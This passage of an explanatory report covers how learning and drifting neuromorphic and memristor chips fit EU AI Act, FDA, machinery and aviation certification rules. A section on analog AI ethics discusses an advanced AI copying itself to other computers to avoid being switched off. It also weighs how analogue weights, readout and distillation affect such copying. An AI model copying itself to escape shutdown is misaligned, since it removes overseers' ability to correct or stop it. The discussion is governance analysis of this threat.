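| Weakly written memristors | 0.64 | 0.98 | 22.5 | 757 |
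| Low supply voltage | 0.73 | 0.99 | 77.3 | 2,500 |

The energy figures combine measurements of the memristor chip with simulations of the processor, and assume that one beat in 100 is abnormal and that inputs arrive every 2 milliseconds. Running the digital network on every beat would take 34 times as much energy as the setup in the first row. Handover kept the answers accurate when the memristors became unreliable, but in the worst case it used up most of the energy saving. An operator could also treat a rising share of handovers as a sign that the memristors have deteriorated.

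In normal operation, the chip still classified 0.2% of abnormal beats as clearly normal, so the processor never examined them. The memristors held fixed weights throughout, but a chip that learned during operation to treat abnormal beats as normal might make many more such errors without producing a tie or an invalid output. Ballet and colleagues also divided the beats at random between training and testing, so beats from one patient could be in both groups, and the scores may be lower for new patients.

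## Certification and audit of hardware that keeps learning

A regulator or test laboratory usually examines only a few units of a product and the design documents, and its approval covers every unit the manufacturer builds to the same design. This works if the units are alike when they leave the factory and keep behaving as the tested units did.

When both conditions hold, a small sample is enough to support a claim about the whole production run. If 59 randomly chosen chips all pass, one can be 95% confident that at least 95% of the run would pass. For hardware that changes, this result applies only to the day of the test, because drift or learning then alters each chip's state.

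A laboratory could instead approve the learning process by letting 59 chips each learn from a different history of use and then testing them. If all of them passed, the same statistics would apply to chips with similar histories, but not to a chip in a robot that goes somewhere none of the 59 had been.

### The European AI Act

The European Union's AI Act places its strictest duties on high-risk systems, which it identifies mainly by their use. A tool that ranks job applicants is high-risk whatever chip it runs on. Before selling such a system, the provider must complete a conformity assessment, which *Article 3* defines as demonstrating that the system meets the Act's requirements.

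These duties do not apply yet. The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending regulation in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as recruitment and education, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already need outside safety approval, such as many medical devices.

The Omnibus also relies on units being alike. If a provider lawfully sold one unit of a high-risk system before these dates, it may keep selling units of the same "type and model" without meeting the new requirements, as long as the design is unchanged. The text does not specify whether weights that a unit learns after its sale count as part of the design.

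Once the duties apply, *Article 15* of the EU Artificial Intelligence Act (European Commission) requires a high-risk system to be appropriately accurate and robust and to perform consistently throughout its lifecycle. The provider must declare the system's accuracy in the instructions for use. For a drifting chip, a factory measurement would soon be out of date, so an honest declaration would give the lowest accuracy expected before the next recalibration. Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025), in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, identify legal shortcomings in these provisions.

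Article 15 also requires developers of systems that continue to learn after sale to reduce the risk of feedback loops, in which biased outputs influence later inputs. For example, a robot that wrongly judges gravel to be unsafe will avoid it, and so never collect the data that would correct the mistake.

The European Commission's *Article 43* requires a new conformity assessment after a "substantial modification". Changes in a system that continues to learn do not count as substantial if the provider determined them in advance, at the first assessment, and described them in the technical documentation. The Commission's *Recital 128*, which explains the rule, adds that the first assessment must have covered these changes.

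Nobody can determine future weights in advance, because they depend on future inputs. The exception is therefore useful only if a provider may define limits instead of exact changes. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a report from the Brussels think tank CERRE, interprets the exception as allowing performance to change through learning as long as it stays within the limits of the original risk assessment. CERRE members including Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft supported or contributed to the series that includes the report. When the report appeared in June, the Commission was still preparing guidelines on substantial modification.

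A provider might specify which layer can learn, how far each weight can move and the lowest acceptable accuracy. Checking accuracy takes a lot of data. If the limit is 88%, a chip whose true accuracy has fallen to 87% will still pass a test of 540 random images nearly a quarter of the time. The provider of a digital chip can also use a log to show that no weight ever left its permitted range, but the provider of an analogue chip has only noisy readings, and a weight may have left its range between them.

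Drift fits the exception poorly, because a chip that drifts is not learning. But the Act's definition of a substantial modification covers only changes that were not foreseen or planned in the first assessment. A provider who documents the expected drift and shows that the system still meets the requirements after that drift can therefore reasonably argue that no new assessment is necessary.

CERRE points out that providers can choose how broadly to define the scope of the first assessment. A broad scope requires more evidence at the start but avoids later reassessments. For most of the uses listed in the Act, the provider also carries out the assessment itself, so an optimistic provider could set wide limits and then approve them.

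Assessing each system separately can miss how a change in one affects the others. In one of CERRE's examples, a hospital system estimates the risk of surgery, and two other systems use its score to advise on anaesthesia and to set alarm thresholds. An approved update to the first system changes the scores, so the other two may receive inputs outside the range on which their makers validated them. A memristor front end that wakes a fixed processor, like the heartbeat monitor described earlier, could cause the same problem if it learned to flag fewer beats.

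An outside body that carries out the assessment must be designated for the type of system involved. The Omnibus lists "AI systems that learn from their environment" as one type, so European law provides for such systems. The list does not distinguish learning in analogue devices from learning in digital memory.

### Medical devices in the United States

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has a more detailed procedure, in which the manufacturer of a medical device can submit a predetermined change control plan with the device. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can later make the changes described in it without a new submission. Congress created the legal basis in December 2022, and the FDA issued final guidance for AI software in December 2024 and reissued it in August 2025. The guidance is not binding.

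It recommends three parts. The first describes the planned changes. The second is a protocol for making them, covering the data, the retraining method, the tests and their pass marks, and how updates reach users. The third assesses the benefits and risks of the changes, individually and together.

The plan should also state whether changes happen automatically and whether they are the same on every device. Learning on a chip is usually automatic and different on every device, the hardest combination to test. A manufacturer that retrains a heartbeat classifier centrally can test one new version on thousands of labelled recordings and send exact copies to every patient, but if each patient's monitor learns by itself, each one needs its own test.

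A fixed set of labelled heartbeats stored on the monitor could test whether it detects common abnormalities, but not whether it correctly classifies its owner's unusual heartbeat, which no doctor has labelled. A plan for a memristor device would also need to cover wear, because a protocol validated on new chips may not be valid for old ones.

European law is less settled for medical devices that continue to learn. Hogan Lovells' *Conformity assessment of continuously learning AI-based medical devices in the EU* finds it unclear how the requirements of the AI Act and the EU's medical device regulation apply together to these devices.

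### Machines and aircraft

The exception for learning in Article 43 does not cover every product. Aviation products already followed their own sector's law, and the Omnibus moved machinery into the same group. The sector rules for these products will include the AI Act's technical requirements, such as those on consistent performance and feedback loops, but the Omnibus does not require them to include Article 43.

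The EU's Machinery Regulation, which applies from January 2027, could matter for the four-legged robot described earlier. It has its own definition of a substantial modification, and it requires machines with "self-evolving behaviour" to stay within a defined task and space of movement. A limit on movement is easier to check than a limit on weights, because a separate fixed controller can enforce it whatever the network has learned. A movement limit does not help if the robot makes a dangerous decision inside the permitted space.

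The second issue of the European Union Aviation Safety Agency's concept paper on machine learning, from March 2024, covers only models that finish learning before approval and are then frozen, so it excludes learning in service. In November 2025 the agency began consulting on more formal specifications for trustworthy AI.

A digital chip with its learning circuits switched off fully meets the requirement that the model be frozen. A memristor chip with fixed weights meets it only approximately, and its maker would have to show that the outputs stay within approved limits between recalibrations. This guidance provides no way to approve a chip that learns in flight, whether its memory is digital or memristor-based.

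### Do neuromorphic chips escape existing audits?

Kashif and colleagues argue that neuromorphic hardware undermines three assumptions behind current regulation. Regulators use the amount of computation as a sign of a model's capability, but spiking chips compute only when pulses arrive and may use very few conventional operations. Auditors expect to inspect weights, but the weights change during use. Rules on training data assume a documented data set, but a device that keeps learning learns from whatever data it encounters.

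The argument about computation is partly right. The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations. Intel's Hala Point, at its peak rate of 20 quadrillion operations per second, would take about 16 years to perform that many, and its operations are not floating-point. But the threshold has little to do with most neuromorphic products. A heart monitor or a recruitment tool can be high-risk however little computation it uses, and the Commission can also designate a general-purpose model below the threshold as posing systemic risk.

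Their main example does not support the argument well. They report that IBM's NorthPole chip ran a language model with 3 billion weights at 42.19 tokens (pieces of text) per second per watt, compared with 0.58 on an Nvidia H100 graphics processor. But NorthPole is a digital inference chip that stores four-bit weights in ordinary on-chip memory and does not learn. In the comparison, NorthPole also handled 28 requests at a time while the H100 handled one, and graphics processors are usually much more efficient when they handle many requests together.

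More importantly, the threshold applies to the computation used for training, which does not change when the finished model runs on an efficient chip. A common estimate is six operations per weight for each training token. If the model had trained on 10 trillion tokens, its training would have taken 1.8 × 10²³ operations, less than 2% of the threshold.

In January 2025 the United States revoked the 2023 executive order that required reports on training runs above 10²⁶ operations, as Ansari (2026) notes in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*. Kashif and colleagues present the order as binding law. Ansari also finds that neither the EU nor the US developed an independent technical check on the figures that companies report, so compute thresholds are weak on conventional hardware too.

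Kashif and colleagues describe on-chip weight updates as inherently difficult to record, freeze or reproduce, citing a paper on Intel's first Loihi chip. That description fits learning in memristors much better than learning on Loihi, which is digital. Hajizada and colleagues could repeat learning exactly on Loihi's successor. A digital chip can still be impossible to inspect if its maker chooses to provide neither a log nor a way to read the weights.

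| | Fixed weights in analogue devices | Learning in analogue devices | Learning in digital memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computation used for training | Countable, since training takes place in software | Pulses are countable, but have no agreed conversion into operations | Countable as arithmetic |
| Weights | Exact targets and noisy readings | Noisy readings | Exact after every update, with a log |
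| Training data | Documented before sale | Known only if the device saves its inputs | Known only if the device saves its inputs |

Their strongest argument is about data, and it also applies to digital chips. A voice device that saved all its audio at ordinary speech quality would store about 2.8 gigabytes a day, including recordings of people who never agreed to be recorded. Avoiding such recordings is one reason to learn on the device. Saving only extracted features takes less space but makes it harder to check the data for bias. An auditor may have to choose between a complete explanation of the weights and the privacy of the people nearby.

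Kashif and colleagues suggest two new measures, the weight-change ratio discussed earlier and the energy used per inference. They report that Loihi 2 uses about 0.0025 millijoules to recognise a handwritten digit, while graphics processors of similar accuracy use 10 to 30 millijoules, at least 4,000 times as much. Energy use is therefore a poor guide to what a system can do or what harm it might cause.

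More usefully, they propose classifying hardware by whether its weights are static, change through continuous learning or change through analogue processes, and adjusting the risk assessment to match. They also recommend building protected audit logs into chips. Ansari argues that hardware for checking compliance with AI rules should aim to make tampering evident, since making it impossible is unrealistic. The same standard would suit a log of what a chip learns, because an auditor who finds a broken seal or a gap in the record can withdraw approval until the chip has returned to a known state.

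### Hard to copy and hard to hold to a specification

Kiener, Bozenhard and colleagues (2026), in *The ethics of analog AI*, suggest that the properties that make analogue hardware hard to audit could also make it safer. An advanced AI system might copy itself to other computers to avoid being switched off, but this would be much harder if its weights worked only on one analogue machine. Analogue hardware also tends to suit a narrow range of tasks, which makes a system easier to isolate.

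Merging analogue systems is also harder. A thousand identical digital chips can learn from different data and then combine their weight changes, so each chip gains what the others learned. Analogue chips cannot simply exchange weight changes, because the same change affects each chip differently. Kiener and colleagues therefore consider analogue hardware the safer choice where dangerous new abilities are likely to emerge or could be catastrophic.

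Kiener and colleagues also note that analogue systems are less repeatable, which makes it harder to ensure that they follow a particular rule or specification. Under the AI Act, the researchers would expect more frequent checks and recalibration, clear limits on where the system may operate, and evidence that it remains stable as it ages. Human supervisors would need simple tolerances and a clear procedure for stepping in. Kiener and colleagues favour digital systems where precision and reliable behaviour are essential.

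Kiener and colleagues argue that the legal right to have personal data erased is harder to exercise on analogue hardware, which they describe as difficult to reprogram. Memristors are easier to rewrite than this description suggests, but removing one person's influence on the weights is still difficult. A digital chip with a complete log can return to a state saved before the person's data arrived and replay everything else. A memristor chip would have to learn again from the remaining data, and would end up with somewhat different weights even if the deleted data had had no effect on the original ones.

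### Mortal computation

Geoffrey Hinton called the idea of weights tied to one machine "mortal computation" in the 2022 paper that introduced the Forward-Forward algorithm. An ordinary program survives the loss of any one computer because it runs equally well on another, but this requires manufacturers to make computers that behave identically. Hinton proposed giving up that requirement so that each machine could use cheap, variable, low-power analogue parts and learn to work with its own peculiarities. Its weights would be useless on other machines, and its knowledge would be lost when the hardware failed.

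Hinton also described distillation, which passes on a network's knowledge by training a new network to reproduce the old one's outputs. The full set of output probabilities carries more information than a label. If the old network gives a photograph a probability of 0.7 for polar bear, 0.2 for brown bear, 0.08 for sloth bear and 0.02 for panda, the new one learns which species look similar as well as which answer is best. The two networks need not have the same weights or even the same kind of hardware.

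Measurements of copying give the containment argument only limited support. When Renaudineau and colleagues rewrote the bear network by program-and-verify, the rewritten version was at first almost as accurate as the original, although they did not use a second chip. A copy might later diverge from the original, but someone who wants to steal or spread a network only needs a working copy, even if its individual devices don't match the original's.

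The copy can also be digital. Anyone who can read the conductances can enter them into a simulation, adjust it until it works well, and then duplicate it without further error. Analogue storage makes the first copy harder but does not prevent later ones. A chip without circuits for reading individual devices would be better protected, but an auditor could not inspect its weights, and someone could still train another model to imitate its outputs.

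The bear experiments and the STELLAR demonstration trained at most a few thousand weights, and none of those networks could make plans or copy itself, so it remains untested whether tying weights to hardware would restrain a far more capable system. Analogue learning, however, is already hard to certify in small systems.

### Networks that assemble themselves

Some hardware lacks even a common design. Rager and Webster, in an undated essay on the online forum LessWrong, discuss networks of nanowires that form when a drop of liquid containing the wires dries on an insulating surface. Each drop produces a different network. Conducting filaments grow and break where wires cross, much as in an oxide memristor. Gaps can also open and close along a wire, which changes the network's connections.

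Approving a type of device would mean little, because no two units are wired the same way. A regulator could approve the manufacturing process, but would probably have to test each network separately. Rager and Webster recommend research on how such networks behave at large scale, as a step towards explaining what AI systems running on them do.

Rager and Webster also worry that hobbyists could one day make capable networks from a kit, which would make monitoring much harder. Conventional chips need cleanrooms and extremely precise equipment, so governments can watch a small number of factories. Rager and Webster compare the problem with existing worries about biological safety and 3D-printed weapons.

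Rager and Webster consider this a distant prospect. They knew of no algorithm that trains such a network purely by changing its junctions and connections, and they call control over those changes the main obstacle. They expect an external digital computer to do the training at first, which would leave an ordinary record to inspect. They also think long-term self-improvement is less likely because the networks have mainly short-term memory.

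### Ideal real-number machines

Analogue computers could be more transparent than digital ones, according to one theoretical argument based on the Blum–Shub–Smale machine. This abstract computer stores real numbers exactly and adds, multiplies or compares them in single steps, so it can check in one step whether a number is exactly zero. A digital computer works with finite strings of digits. If it receives the number one digit at a time, it can never confirm that the number is zero, because even after a million zeros the next digit could be a 1.

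In 2024, Holger Boche, Adalbert Fono and Gitta Kutyniok, also a co-author of the paper by Kiener and colleagues, applied this difference to AI. They treated transparency as a mathematical property of an algorithm and showed that the type of computer may affect whether a system can have it. In some cases, digital computation gives false results that the ideal machine avoids. Such problems can arise when a device such as a medical scanner reconstructs an image from indirect measurements.

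Kiener and colleagues accept that nobody can build the ideal machine, and consider it an open question how closely practical analogue computers can approximate it. Noise is the main obstacle. The low-noise phase-change array of Syed and colleagues achieved slightly more than 5 bits of precision in matrix calculations, while a standard digital number has 53 significant bits. Wolfgang Maass and Pekka Orponen proved in 1998 that, under common kinds of noise, an analogue network with a fixed number of units can recognise no more patterns than a digital machine with a finite number of states.

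The transparency result therefore does not apply to memristor chips. The ideal machine's advantage depends on exact comparisons, and a reading of 50 µS with an error of 1 µS cannot establish that a conductance is exactly 50 µS.
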